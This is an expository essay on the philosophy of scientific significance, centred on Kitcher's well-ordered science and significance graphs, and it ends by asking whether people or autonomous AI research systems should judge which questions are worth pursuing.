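# Scientific significance and who sets the research agenda, from well-ordered science to AI researchers

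## What is scientific significance, and why does it matter who judges it?

Scientific significance is what makes a truth or a question worth a community's research effort. A careful study can establish a true claim even if the question was never worth investigating. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines making a bold conjecture about how many times the letter "e" occurs in a university library, and then investigating it with responsible and sophisticated methods. A team could scan the books, estimate the scanner's error rate, publish the figures and let a rival team repeat the count. The result would be well supported, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want it. Magnus calls this sort of thing "data fetishism" and expects some people to deny that it is real science, although there is nothing wrong with the method.

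There is no end to such truths. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, mentions the infinity of truths about what is in his office and how it is arranged over time. Researchers, money and instruments are limited, so any research community looks into only a tiny part of what it could find out. The truth of the answers cannot explain which questions it chose, because the questions it passed over have true answers too.

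### Truth, soundness and significance

People easily confuse the truth, soundness and significance of a piece of research, which are separate matters. A claim is true if the world is as the claim describes it. Research is sound if the researchers used methods that could support their conclusion, and used them properly. It is significant if the question deserved the effort. Part of the confusion comes from the word "scientific", which people use to praise both careful work and important work.

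Research can do well on one of these judgments and badly on another. Someone might guess the right number of e's without opening a book, and then the claim would be true but the work behind it worthless. A team might do everything properly and still publish a wrong number because its scanner had a fault that nobody could have detected. Research can also seem important without being sound. Magnus points out that Francis Bacon, Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton all thought alchemy a significant line of enquiry, and today it counts as shoddy science at best.

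### Kitcher's account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) credits Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher now emeritus at Columbia University, with opening the choice of research questions to philosophical scrutiny. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that no absolute standard ranks research projects by importance and asks how a democratic society should choose among them. His later *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) also covers how results are accepted and applied and how dissent is handled. Magnus recalls that Kitcher still treated significance as unproblematic in a 1993 book, before he changed his mind.

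The first half of the 2001 book defends realism, the view that the sciences sometimes deliver the truth about a world independent of human cognition. Realism had been contested in the "science wars" of the 1990s, when defenders of science attacked scholars in the humanities and social sciences for treating it as a set of narratives. Dale Jamieson's review of the book, *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2002), describes Kitcher's realism as weaker than that of science's keenest defenders, but it is still realism about truth. Kitcher does treat significance as relative. On Magnus's reading, calling a question significant always means that it is significant for some particular inquirers, and this relativism does not extend to truth.

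The significance of a research question can depend on people's interests even when the answer does not. Magnus gives the example of weapons research. Whether a technique raises the yield of a nuclear warhead doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of nuclear war, but whether the technique is worth looking for depends on wanting bigger explosions. Kitcher compares science to mapmaking. As Brown explains the comparison, a subway map distorts the geography and leaves out most of the streets, while a topographic map shows changes in elevation but is a poor guide to a city, and neither map is false for that reason. The mapmaker's purpose determines what the map shows but doesn't change the terrain. Hardly anyone would dispute that the importance of research with a practical end depends on interests. Pure research is a harder case, and there Kitcher appeals to natural curiosity, a shared human interest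 in certain questions regardless of their use.

Magnus discusses at length an objection by another philosopher, Jeremy Simon, to tying significance to a community. If science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on what a community cares about, then a change in the community could make a scientific project unscientific even if the researchers do nothing differently. For example, before the discovery of the bacillus that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. The discovery removed the reason for those studies, which raises the question of whether an epidemiologist still collecting figures in the tropics stopped doing science that day.

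Magnus answers that "not science" can mean a different kind of activity, botched work, or work on trivia, and that Kitcher's talk of significant truth bears only on the charge of triviality. The epidemiologist's work had become pointless, though its figures were still accurate and its methods careful. Brown also reads Kitcher as ranking the parts of science by importance without saying which activities count as science. Magnus's reply seems right, and it matters in practice because nobody could have learned that the tropical study had become pointless by inspecting its data or methods. They would have had to know what the figures were for and what had happened in a laboratory elsewhere.

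Philosophers of science had mostly studied soundness. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book, Kitcher complains that for seventy years their central question had been when evidence justifies accepting a statement. He objects that anyone who wants only to avoid false beliefs can succeed by believing nothing. Researchers risk error because they hope to gain something, so an account of good research has to say what is worth gaining. Kitcher's answer is significant truth. He calls significance "thoroughly context-dependent" and concludes that there is no general rule for weighing importance against the chance of being wrong.

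Under Kitcher's 2001 proposal, the public does not weigh the evidence. Longino, in *Science and the Common Good*, summarises the proposal as public control over the choice of research and over its applications, "but not methods". Kitcher does, however, let citizens rule out some methods on moral grounds, such as experiments that harm people without their consent, even though such experiments could be scientifically sound.

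The view that interests affect only significance fits Kitcher's 2001 book better than his 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*. Brown, reviewing the later book, reports that Kitcher takes up an argument the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the decision should take account of how bad an error would be. A claim that a drug is safe for children needs stronger evidence than a claim about the letter "e". On Kitcher's later view, a community that accepts a claim as public knowledge judges it both true enough and significant enough. Values affect both judgments, though not whether the drug is in fact safe. The later book also counts moral and political values as part of significance from the start, whereas the earlier one began with practical use and curiosity and added the other values afterwards.

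### The research agenda

A research agenda is the set of questions a community pursues, together with the share of resources each one receives. Kitcher describes setting the agenda as committing investigators and equipment, in particular amounts, to particular projects, and he notes that work that could help treat diabetes might rule out research on malaria. Everyone involved may agree that both diseases deserve study, but they still have to divide the money, and people who live with malaria would probably divide it differently from people who do not.

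In practice, no single person or body sets the whole research agenda. Kitcher lists pressures on it from a largely uninformed public, competing technology companies, and scientists who want to study particular problems or use the instruments they already have. His standard, well-ordered science, compares the resulting agenda with the one that representatives of the public would choose in an ideal deliberation, after learning the facts and hearing what others need.

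On Kitcher's view, it matters a great deal who judges which questions are significant, because the facts alone don't settle it. If they did, it would matter little which competent person judged, and judges could check one another as chemists check each other's measurements. But if people with different interests took charge, the agenda might change even though neither group had made a factual mistake. The change may also be hard to notice from inside a laboratory, because an experiment can show that a hypothesis is false but not that a question is trivial.

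### AI research systems and the dispute about them

Until recently, all the candidates for this job were human. AI research systems, built on AI models, now carry out several stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, testing them and writing up the results. One forerunner, a robot from the 2000s called Adam, represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised their probabilities. King (2026), whose team built Adam, regards it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Systems that use large language models cover much more ground. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine-learning research, writes the code, runs the experiments, and drafts and reviews the paper. One of its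 papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister 2026) introduces a system of the same name that starts from a given problem and, without human help, develops hypotheses, runs experiments and simulates peer review. In tests based on papers from the leading machine-learning conferences, its solutions consistently outperformed the best human ones. Self-driving laboratories select an experiment, carry it out with robots and use the result to select the next, in fields from catalysis to protein engineering. Some systems can work with different degrees of human involvement. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha 2026) describes one that collaborated with human researchers on a paper accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference and also worked on machine-learning problems fully autonomously.

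King grades the scientific autonomy of these systems from 0, an ordinary computational tool, to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set. At level 4, people set the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points, and the system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain. At level 5, the system also identifies the important problems, with all of science open to it. As of 2026, King judges that systems usually work in domains that people chose and rarely decide independently which problems are important. He treats autonomy as separate from the importance of the results, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce work as trivial as the letter count.

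The dispute concerns the step from level 4 to level 5. According to one view, people can keep judging which questions are significant while AI proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results. People might also keep some later decisions. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, while AI continuously reviews the hypotheses against the accumulating results and records the link between each result and the hypothesis behind it.

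The opposing view is that nobody can research a question well, even one chosen by someone else, without judging what is important. Researchers decide which odd result to pursue, which of fifty workable hypotheses to spend the next month on, and when a line of work is no longer worth continuing. If these are judgments of significance, then an AI system that makes them well is already a judge of significance, even if a person chose the original question.

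Both sides can accept that a person gave the first instruction, but they disagree about how much it settles. If a stated goal and the facts together determine how important every smaller question is, then people control the agenda as long as they write the goals. But if someone has to keep judging what matters as results come in, the system sets part of the agenda through its many small choices, and it becomes important to know whose interests those choices serve.

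## Can the facts alone settle which truths are significant?

If there were an absolute standard of significance, an AI system that knew enough about the world could rank research questions without asking what people want. Kitcher argues against such a standard by elimination. He takes the most plausible candidates in turn and tries to show that each one counts trivial truths as significant, or cannot explain why the truths it selects are worth having.

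### The ideal atlas

Kitcher compares science with mapmaking and considers an ideal atlas, a set of maps that would serve every purpose anyone could have. If such an atlas were possible, cartographers could work towards it without thinking about what maps are for. Brown explains that Kitcher thinks it is impossible because people have endlessly many uses for maps, and these uses compete for space on the page. An electoral map, which shows how counties voted, would be harder to read with all the rivers, roads and hills drawn in. No map could serve every purpose, because only the territory itself contains enough information.

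*Maps, narratives, and abstraction* (2008) points out that maps can still be better or worse, since each makes definite claims about where things are. A map that puts a town on the wrong side of a river is wrong for everybody. But we cannot use accuracy to choose between a correct electoral map and a correct geological one.

The comparison makes an interest-free standard look unlikely without ruling it out, because science, unlike mapmaking, might have a bottom layer. Pirtle (2007) quotes Kitcher on this possibility in *Democratizing Nanotechnology*, a thesis on Kitcher and science policy. If all the sciences formed a unity, there would be a fundamental set of maps from which people could construct any other map they needed. Kitcher has to argue separately about whether the sciences do form such a unity.

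### Counting truths

Leading to further truths makes a truth significant only if those further truths are themselves significant. Magnus points out that a truth may only help someone to catalogue trivia. For example, knowing how a library shelves its books would speed up a count of the letter "e" in them, but that would not make the knowledge important. Someone still has to explain what makes the further truths significant, and saying that they lead to more truths raises the same question again.

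Another proposal is to treat all truths as equal and prefer the research that yields more of them, but most research yields infinitely many. Someone who learns that a shelf holds forty books also learns that it holds fewer than forty-one, fewer than forty-two, and so on. Two infinite lists are the same size if the items on each can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. By that measure, counting books yields as many truths as a theory of heredity does.

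If one body of knowledge contains everything in another and more, the larger one seems better to have, even without counting. Magnus accepts this but thinks it helps very little. Scientific theories are rarely related in this way. Genetics does not contain geology, for example. The rule also doesn't measure how much better the larger body is, which a funder would need to know before paying for the extra part. Someone who thinks significance depends on interests can also accept the rule.

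### Laws, unity, causes and understanding

Philosophers have more often said that science aims at a special kind of truth, such as the laws of nature, a unified account of the world, or the basic causal processes. Kitcher asks why each of these would be so valuable to have. Practical benefits can't be the answer here, because they depend on what people need.

Religion once gave people a reason to rank laws of nature above other truths. According to Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, seventeenth-century natural philosophers believed that a wise creator had imprinted general rules on the world, so discovering the rules meant learning the creator's thoughts. A physicist without this belief may be just as eager to find laws, but needs another reason to value them so highly. Laws also leave out much that seems important. Kitcher lists questions he considers significant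 apart from any use, such as when human language evolved and whether non-human animals can count, and people do not ask these questions in order to find a law.

Unification looked more promising, and in the 1980s Kitcher himself defended an account of explanation based on it. On this account, a theory unifies when it yields many varied conclusions from a few patterns of reasoning. The patterns must also be strict, since a loose one such as "God wills it" fits any conclusion. Kitcher later explained that to make the account precise, he would have needed ways to count conclusions, to weigh their variety against their number, and to choose between a few looser patterns and a larger set of stricter ones. He raises these as difficulties for a theory of explanation, but they matter for significance as well. Someone who prefers ten varied results to a hundred similar ones needs a reason, and it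 is hard to see how the results themselves could provide it.

Kitcher thinks the best traditional candidate is objective understanding. On this view, science would aim for a store of explanations that are correct regardless of what anyone happens to ask. If the store held an explanation for every possible question, it would include explanations of every triviality, so it would have to be systematic instead. The obvious way to make it systematic is to unify the sciences by reducing the others to physics.

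Kitcher doubts that reduction would produce the explanations people want. In London in 1700, as in other years, more boys were born than girls. A complete physical history would follow every conception and pregnancy without explaining why this happened year after year. The biologist Ronald Fisher gave a better explanation. If one sex is scarcer at maturity, parents who tend to produce that sex have an evolutionary advantage, so the numbers of the two sexes at maturity tend to even out. Boys are more likely than girls to die in childhood, so more boys have to be born.

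A defender of objective understanding who drops reduction cannot pick out the significant truths by asking whether they belong to the complete causal history of some event, because every truth does. Even the position of a book on an office floor can cause somebody to trip. The London example also shows that a causal history may not be the right explanation. Counting the explanations in which a truth figures does not help either. As Brown reports the argument, every truth figures in infinitely many possible explanations, as many as there are points on a line if time is continuous.

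Kitcher argues by elimination, so he may have missed a standard that works. Such a standard would have to exclude banal truths without relying on the fact that they bore us. None of the candidates so far does this, which is a good reason to doubt that the facts alone can settle which truths are significant, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

### Truths worth knowing for themselves

Kitcher used to hold the opposite view. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993) he attributed to the scientific community an "impersonal epistemic aim of fathoming the structure of the world". Pirtle quotes his comparison of scientists with children working on a large jigsaw puzzle. Some fit a few pieces together, some take apart pieces that others joined wrongly, and some connect finished chunks. Kitcher allowed that there might be no complete picture to arrive at, so his position did not depend on a final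 theory of everything. He thought research topics change so much over the decades because the smaller questions are replaced, while the main questions they arise from stay the same. Darwin and his critic Richard Owen disagreed about a great deal, but both wanted biology to explain the diversity of living things.

Kitcher later argued that this view fails because any truth can be a piece of the puzzle, though part of its appeal is that it explains how researchers with different politics and funders can agree that a result is important. Pirtle concludes that Kitcher still believed that scientific explanations improve over time, but no longer believed that this improvement makes research significant apart from human concerns. The example of Darwin and Owen is also weak because it shows only that people with rival theories can share an interest, not that the interest gives a reason to someone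 who lacks it.

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout (2005) defend a view like the one Kitcher abandoned. They judge ways of forming beliefs by whether they reliably produce true beliefs about significant matters, and they count a truth as significant if knowing it promotes human well-being or has value in itself. They think truths about the physical or social structure of the world have value in themselves. Their example, which Magnus quotes, is the search for the Higgs boson at the particle physics laboratories CERN and Fermilab. They say the physicists had reasons to look for it even without any prospect of practical results, because the knowledge itself was valuable. Physicists at CERN found the particle in 2012, and few people would say the discovery needs a practical use to have value.

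Kitcher had discussed the same example, the superconducting supercollider, a few years earlier in *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book. Congress eventually refused to pay for this American machine, which was meant to find the Higgs boson. Its defenders, whom Kitcher calls the "scientific faithful", argue that a clearer picture of what the universe is made of is worthwhile for its own sake, just as it is worthwhile to know how the Earth formed. They add that fundamental research tends to prove useful eventually, as when breeding experiments on fruit flies led to medical genetics. That may be true, but it is an argument from usefulness and doesn't support the claim that the knowledge is valuable in itself.

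Magnus complains that Bishop and Trout assert the objective value of such knowledge without arguing for it. That may be a little harsh, since justifications have to end somewhere, and anyone who says that friendship is good in itself is in much the same position. A more serious problem is that "the structure of the world" covers too much. The distribution of the letter "e" across a library's shelves is part of the physical structure of the world. If Bishop and Trout meant only the fundamental structure, they would exclude the letter count, but they would also exclude the origin of language and most of history.

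Even if knowledge of the Higgs boson has value in itself, somebody has to compare that value with the value of other knowledge. Kitcher reports that the physicists asked for roughly ten times what the genome project cost, and the money could have paid for answers to many other questions. He denies that particle physics will produce a theory from which the rest of science follows. He concludes that the field's significance lies in "the interest for us" of finding out what matter is ultimately made of.

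Goodstein, who reviewed the book for *American Scientist*, was not persuaded. He writes that some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions, and that the existing system tends to identify these scientists and give them the resources they need. Perhaps they do have such an instinct, but it could be a talent for seeing which questions will lead to things people care about, much as a good cook can tell in advance what guests will enjoy. If so, the instinct doesn't show that significance is independent of what people care about.

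### Natural curiosity

If only practical interests counted, Kitcher's view would be what Magnus describes as a crude kind of pragmatism, on which a truth matters only if it helps people to control nature. Dinosaurs would be worth studying only if fossils helped someone to find minerals or win an argument. Kitcher avoids this by counting natural curiosity as a second source of significance, alongside practical need. It covers such questions as how living things grow, what the past was like and what is in the night sky. Magnus's example is a child in a museum looking up at the jaws of a Tyrannosaurus. Kitcher's significance graphs trace how questions derive importance from one another, and every chain in them begins with a practical need or with this kind of curiosity.

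Because Kitcher counts curiosity as a source of significance, he can agree with Bishop and Trout that the Higgs boson was worth finding even without a use for it. But if a community lost all interest in what matter is made of, Bishop and Trout would have to say it was overlooking something valuable, while on Kitcher's 2001 view it might be making no mistake.

Brown thinks that curiosity is too weak to support so much of science. He applies Kitcher's own test to it, asking what is so valuable about satisfying curiosity. Kitcher replies, in effect, that healthy people are curious about such things, and that we think something is wrong with people who are interested in nothing or obsessed with trifles. But a defender of laws of nature could equally say that something is wrong with people who don't care about laws. This objection is good, but Kitcher can answer that he claims less than his opponents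 do. His account requires people to be curious, while theirs requires the knowledge to be valuable whether or not anyone is curious. That justifies holding him to an easier test, but it also means that his account gives someone who isn't curious no reason to value the knowledge.

Brown also doubts that curiosity is as widely shared as the word "natural" suggests. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria confessed that he lacked enthusiasm for the "big problems" of the universe and the early Earth. If Luria did not share the curiosity behind astronomy, it is unlikely that everyone else does. Kitcher would then have to either lower the standing of astronomy or let astronomers judge their own importance. Magnus adds that what excites a class of students can depend on whether the lesson comes before or after lunch.

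Brown's remaining worry is that practical needs will always win. The supercollider fits this prediction, since the politicians who turned it down judged other demands more urgent. Supporters of the genome project often stressed its medical benefits in public, and it received funding. By 2013 Kitcher accepted that pure curiosity has to compete with other human needs, but he thought it could sometimes win if a question interested enough people strongly enough.

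### Problems that arise in practice

Brown's alternative comes from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. Peirce distinguished real doubt from doubt that exists only on paper. Anybody can write down a question, but a walker who comes to an unexpected fork has to decide which way to go. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives us about everything. The question of whether it exists is connected to every field of research, because if it did, nobody could trust any observation, yet no laboratory is working on it. Brown concludes that a question can be connected to everything in science without being significant.

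Dewey located the doubt in the whole situation, not just in somebody's mind. Suppose, for example, that a doctor prescribes the usual antibiotic and the patient does not get better. Something has gone wrong with the treatment, and the doctor cannot carry on as before. Brown calls this a genuine problem, meaning an interruption to something people are doing. The activity need not be useful; his examples include composing a concerto and building a system of mathematical axioms.

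The significance of a genuine problem depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Even slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines is crucial because vaccination is so important to medicine. A problem that undermined the foundations of high-energy physics might be significant even to someone who placed little value on the field. To convince others that their question matters, researchers therefore have to show that the problem is real and serious, and sometimes that the activity is worth continuing. Brown thinks this account also better explains why new fields such as chaos theory and computer science aroused intense interest before they had many links to established questions.

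The account is partly factual, but it still depends on interests. Whether the antibiotic worked is a fact, and the doctor cannot make the problem disappear by losing interest in it. But the failure counts as a disruption only because the doctor is trying to cure the patient. And nobody can discover how important an activity is just by watching it. Suppose a library had employed letter-counters for a century, and their scanner began to give a different total each time. The counters would have a genuine and severe problem, but outsiders would still wonder why the letters needed counting.

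Brown accepts most of this. He grants that a genuine problem may belong to a practice that other people don't care about, and that judging its importance involves social values. He wanted to base significance on what people actually do instead of a feeling that everyone supposedly shares. Within a field this is an improvement, because it helps researchers tell a real difficulty from an idle question. It helps less in deciding which fields to have. Brown says that the established sciences came to matter through a complicated history, and that we can be more certain that they matter than of any simple theory of why. That may well be true, but it doesn't give much of an answer to someone who wants to close a physics department.

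Kitcher later moved closer to Brown's view. Brown notes in his review of Kitcher's 2011 book that significance now belongs mainly to problems that need solving and no longer to truths.

### Relative but not arbitrary

If significance depends on interests, researchers can no longer use the familiar defence that their project is pure science and so need not be compared with other uses of the money. Kitcher describes a chemist who studies a molecule purely because its structure is a fascinating puzzle, although chemists first noticed it because an earlier generation wanted a cheap way to calm public concern about conditions in mines. He also argues that even harmless research may be unjustified because of the good its researchers could have done elsewhere. He does not think this counts against theoretical work in general, and he suspects that the search for a unified theory of the fundamental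 forces would still be justified.

Significance depends on what people want, but it isn't arbitrary, because people can't make a truth significant just by deciding that it is. Once it is clear what they want, the facts determine a great deal about what is worth finding out, and people can get it wrong. For example, after the discovery of the syphilis bacterium, anyone who still hoped to find the cause of the disease by studying the seasons was mistaken.

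People can also criticise the interests themselves. Brown reports Kitcher's view that people want science to be free of values because they see value judgments as mere expressions of preference, although in practice nobody is a complete relativist about them. Someone's aims may rest on a false belief or ignore what other people need. In his later work, Kitcher ties significance to what people would agree on after correcting such faults. If there is nothing definite they would agree on, people can still criticise particular priorities as ignorant or selfish, but some disagreements about what to study will have no correct answer.

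The relativism does not extend to truth either, even though scientists describe the world in many different ways. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) denies that a complete account of nature is a coherent ideal, but he insists that all accurate partial accounts are consistent with one another. Niels Bohr's model of the atom contradicted the electromagnetic theory of its time, and physicists typically treat such a conflict as a reason for more research, not as evidence that each theory is true for the people who find it useful.

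## How does a small research question inherit its importance from a larger one?

Most research questions would not interest many people for their own sake. A biologist may spend years finding out how a worm switches off one of its genes, and few outsiders will care about the gene. More of them will care how a single cell grows into an animal with a gut and a nervous system, which the work on the gene helps explain. How the animal grows is a source question, one that matters in its own right. The question about the gene has derived significance: it matters only because answering it helps answer another question that matters.

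Kitcher diagrams these connections in significance graphs. He uses them to explain why a community that wants to understand life or cure disease ends up paying for research on things few people have heard of.

### Nodes and arrows

A significance graph consists of nodes joined by arrows. In the definition that Magnus quotes from Kitcher, some nodes are questions that people in a field are trying to answer, and others are claims they make. A node can also be a technique, a piece of equipment or a part of the natural world, so a microscope or a strain of fruit fly could be a node. An arrow pointing into a node means that the node inherits significance from the node at the other end. The arrows therefore run from larger questions to smaller ones, although it is the answers to the smaller questions that help answer the larger ones.

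Kitcher's main example is part of a graph for developmental biology, the study of how organisms grow and take shape. As Magnus describes it, the development of organisms is significant, which makes the mechanisms of cell division significant, which in turn makes the question of how cells switch genes off significant. Kitcher calls this graph "extremely partial" and draws a second that shares some of its nodes. Magnus warns against taking the diagrams too literally, since they only illustrate how some questions get their importance from others.

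One question can help with another in several ways. Brown mentions technical questions that scientists have to settle before they can answer a larger one, data that serve as evidence for a claim, and experiments suggested by a comprehensive theory. Very abstract work can also raise a very specific question. Kitcher (1999), in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology*, describes James Murray's mathematical model of how mammals get their coat patterns. Murray supposed that chemicals react and spread across the surface of the body, and he showed that the resulting pattern depends on the size of the surface, so a spotted animal can have a striped tail but a striped animal can't have a spotted one. The model doesn't identify the chemicals, which gives biologists a reason to look for them, and this question about a few molecules can get its importance from people's curiosity about animals' coats. What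 biologists find may force Murray's successors to rebuild the model.

A technique ought to get its importance from the questions it helps to answer, but researchers sometimes start from the technique. Kitcher remarks that people have taken up questions because they could answer them with the tools of molecular biology. Such a question may turn out to be important, but having the tools to answer it doesn't make it so.

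Helping to answer a trivial question doesn't make another question important, so some questions must have importance they didn't inherit. The chains in Kitcher's graphs begin with questions that matter because of a practical need or natural curiosity, shown as nodes with no arrows pointing into them.

### Mixed sources

Many nodes inherit their significance from both curiosity and practical aims. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Kitcher traces her significance partly to broad questions about development and partly to what cloning promised for farming and medicine. After Dolly, researchers could ask whether some mammals are easier to clone than others, or which cells make the best donors. The answers would satisfy curiosity and might also help people breed livestock.

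For this reason Kitcher thinks that nobody can label each node in a graph as pure or applied science. He imagines a row of researchers who all work on cloning, with an embryologist who only wants to understand development at one end, a breeder who only wants a better pig at the other, and someone who cares equally about both somewhere in the middle. Neighbours differ so slightly that any boundary would be arbitrary, and two of them might well be running the same experiment. Whether a researcher is doing pure science depends on her reasons. Kitcher adds that she must also be able to justify ignoring the practical uses of her results, which requires looking at where else the arrows in the graph lead.

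### Why a graph has a date

Each of Kitcher's graphs records what people in the field know at a particular time. Magnus rejects the alternative of drawing the connections that really hold, whether or not anyone has noticed them. He considers it as a way to deal with Gregor Mendel's work on peas, whose importance scientists recognised only after his death. But people who had such a graph would already know many of the facts that research is supposed to discover, so they would have no reason to look for them.

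Graphs also differ by field and point of view. Someone interested in embryos and someone interested in one particular breakthrough will draw different graphs, and the same question may be central in one and marginal in the other. Kitcher regards such graphs as compatible, as he does a subway map and a topographic map of the same city.

Studies of syphilis and the seasons show how much a question's importance can depend on when it is asked. Magnus takes the example from a 1935 book by the physician Ludwik Fleck and draws a graph of four questions: how to maintain human health, how to treat syphilis, what causes it, and how cases vary with climate and season. The last three inherit their importance from the first. Treating syphilis matters for health, finding the cause would help with treatment, and the seasonal figures might have helped with finding the cause or with treatment.

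When scientists in Berlin identified the bacterium in 1905, the arrows pointing to the seasonal question went away, as Magnus puts it, and questions about the bacterium became significant instead. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory, for instance, later found the drug Salvarsan by testing arsenic compounds on infected rabbits. The seasonal question lost its importance even though people wanted a treatment for syphilis just as much in 1906 as in 1904.

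### The syphilis example in numbers

Kitcher puts no numbers on his graphs, but a calculation invented for this report makes the inheritance easier to follow. In it, a smaller question's value equals the larger question's value multiplied by how much answering the smaller one raises the chance of answering the larger one.

Suppose an effective treatment for syphilis is worth 10, in arbitrary units. If knowing the cause raises the chance of finding a treatment by 0.3, it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If good seasonal data raise the chance of finding the cause by 0.05, they are worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Once somebody has found the cause, the data can no longer raise the chance of finding it, so their worth falls to 0, although a treatment is still worth 10.

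The figure for the cause is well below 1 because knowing what causes a disease doesn't guarantee a treatment, and doctors may find a treatment without knowing the cause. For example, they gave mercury to syphilis patients for centuries before anyone knew what caused the disease.

The data became worthless in this calculation because they had only one use. Suppose hospitals had also wanted the data to plan for the busiest months, and that this use was worth 0.1. The data would then have been worth 0.25 before the discovery and 0.1 after it. Someone has to check every arrow that leads to a line of research, including those that start in other people's fields, to know that it has become pointless.

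Multiplying along a chain also makes distant research look unimportant. If five steps separate a laboratory question from the treatment, and each step carries a factor of 0.3, the question inherits only about 0.002 of the treatment's importance. Basic research can still rate highly if many chains pass through it. Kitcher defends part of the Human Genome Project in roughly this way. He thought the most important biology done with the project's money was the mapping and sequencing of bacteria, yeast, worms and flies, because those data make many later projects easier. With the full sequence of a fly, for example, biologists can find out which genes are active in which cells, which gives them clues to the main pathways of development, and these may be similar in very different animals.

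A more serious flaw in the calculation is that it treats each piece of knowledge separately, when two discoveries may be valuable only in combination. Kitcher wrote in 2001 that biologists had known the molecular details of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century without finding a successful way to tackle the disease. They knew that the altered haemoglobin clumps when oxygen is low, and that the stiffened blood cells then block small vessels. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment that edits the patient's own blood-forming cells, using a technique that nobody had in 2001. Before that technique existed, an honest estimate of how much the molecular details would help patients might have been close to zero. Crediting the treatment's whole value to both the old knowledge and the new technique would count it twice. No single number on an arrow can represent a discovery's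 value, because the right number depends on what else people know.

### Choosing sources and tracing arrows

Drawing an arrow means making a factual claim, which can be false, that answering one question would help to answer another. If the seasons had no bearing on the cause of syphilis, the arrow to the seasonal studies was a mistake from the start, even though everybody accepted it. It was still a reasonable guess, because in the 1850s John Snow had linked cholera to dirty water by studying where the cases occurred, long before most doctors believed that a bacterium caused the disease.

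Tracing the arrows in a significance graph therefore takes expertise. Jeremy Simon read Kitcher as saying that an ideal deliberation among members of the community produces its graph. Magnus disagrees. On his reading, the deliberators choose which questions matter in themselves, and experts then use the best available science to work out which projects inherit importance from those choices. For example, if a community votes that it wants a treatment for syphilis, experts must still determine whether seasonal data will help to find one.

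Choosing a source question doesn't take this kind of expertise. A patient doesn't need to know microbiology to want a treatment, and a microbiologist has no special authority to tell him that he should care more about the origin of the universe. Brown reports that Kitcher makes a similar division in his 2011 book, deferring to scientists where appropriate but recognizing no experts on value judgments. If choosing source questions can be separated from the work that does need expertise, people could keep the choice for themselves and hand over that work to scientists or machines.

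They are a little less separate than Magnus's reading suggests. Kitcher wants the deliberators to look at significance graphs before deciding what they want, because they will start out knowing very little about what research could do. Someone who has never wondered about worms may become curious after learning what they reveal about embryos. People also state means as if they were goals. A town that asks for a cure for cholera may mostly want its people to stop dying of it, and an engineer who knows about sewers can then correct the request without overruling anybody's values.

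The public misunderstood how the genome project would lead to better medicine. Its supporters told Congress about medical breakthroughs, and people took this to mean that cures were close. Kitcher expected the immediate practical result to be a large number of genetic tests, often with little advice to offer those who took them. The biologists mostly had a longer chain in mind, from the sequences of simple organisms to an understanding of development and physiology, and then to medicine. Kitcher thinks citizens might well have supported the project anyway if somebody had explained this chain and its history. Early geneticists had made a similar choice when they worked on organisms that were easy to study instead of going straight to human disease.

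The arrows that experts find today depend partly on whose wishes counted in the past, because research in one direction tends to make further research in that direction cheaper or more likely to succeed. Kitcher gives a hypothetical example about contraception. Before the Pill existed, most women would have preferred a pill for men and most men a pill for women, but only the men's preference influenced the research, so scientists developed the female pill. Even if both kinds later receive equal funding, the female pill has a head start, so a male pill can be expected to cost more or have worse side effects. Many women who would prefer a male pill at equal cost may now reasonably choose the female one. Kitcher calls this a "Nonrepresentational Ratchet". He offers the story as a possibility and says it would take detailed sociological work to find out whether it is true.

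If something like it is true, experts could trace every arrow in the present graph correctly and still pass on an old injustice. They would correctly report that research on the female pill is more promising. To notice that anything was wrong, somebody would have to ask why it was more promising, and even an accurate graph of the present wouldn't show that.

### Why a graph can't set the agenda

The arrows in a graph have no weights, so, as Magnus points out, the graph shows which projects are significant but not how significant each one is compared with the others. A funder who learns that both seasonal data and rabbit experiments bear on the treatment of syphilis still doesn't know how to divide the money between them.

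Weights can't be set simply by counting arrows. The problem of Descartes's evil demon would rank near the top, and Brown doubts that more important problems always have more connections to the rest of science.

The invented numbers above supplied weights, but they gave a treatment the same value, 10, for everyone. Magnus also objects that people may care about different source questions, and a graph provides no way to combine their interests. Suppose a clinical project would raise the chance of a treatment by 0.02, and a laboratory project would raise the chance of understanding how embryos develop by 0.1. Anna values the treatment at 10 and the understanding at 1, while Ben values them at 5 and 4. The clinical project is then worth 0.2 to Anna and 0.1 to Ben, and the laboratory project is worth 0.1 to Anna and 0.4 to Ben. They rank the projects in opposite orders even though they accept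 the same graph and the same probabilities.

Adding up their scores gives 0.3 for the clinical project and 0.5 for the laboratory, so Ben's choice wins. But one of Anna's units may not represent the same strength of desire as one of Ben's. If Anna is in pain and each of her units should count for ten of his, the totals become 2.1 and 1.4, and the clinical project wins. Knowing microbiology doesn't help anyone decide how to compare their units, but whoever does decide also determines which project gets the money.

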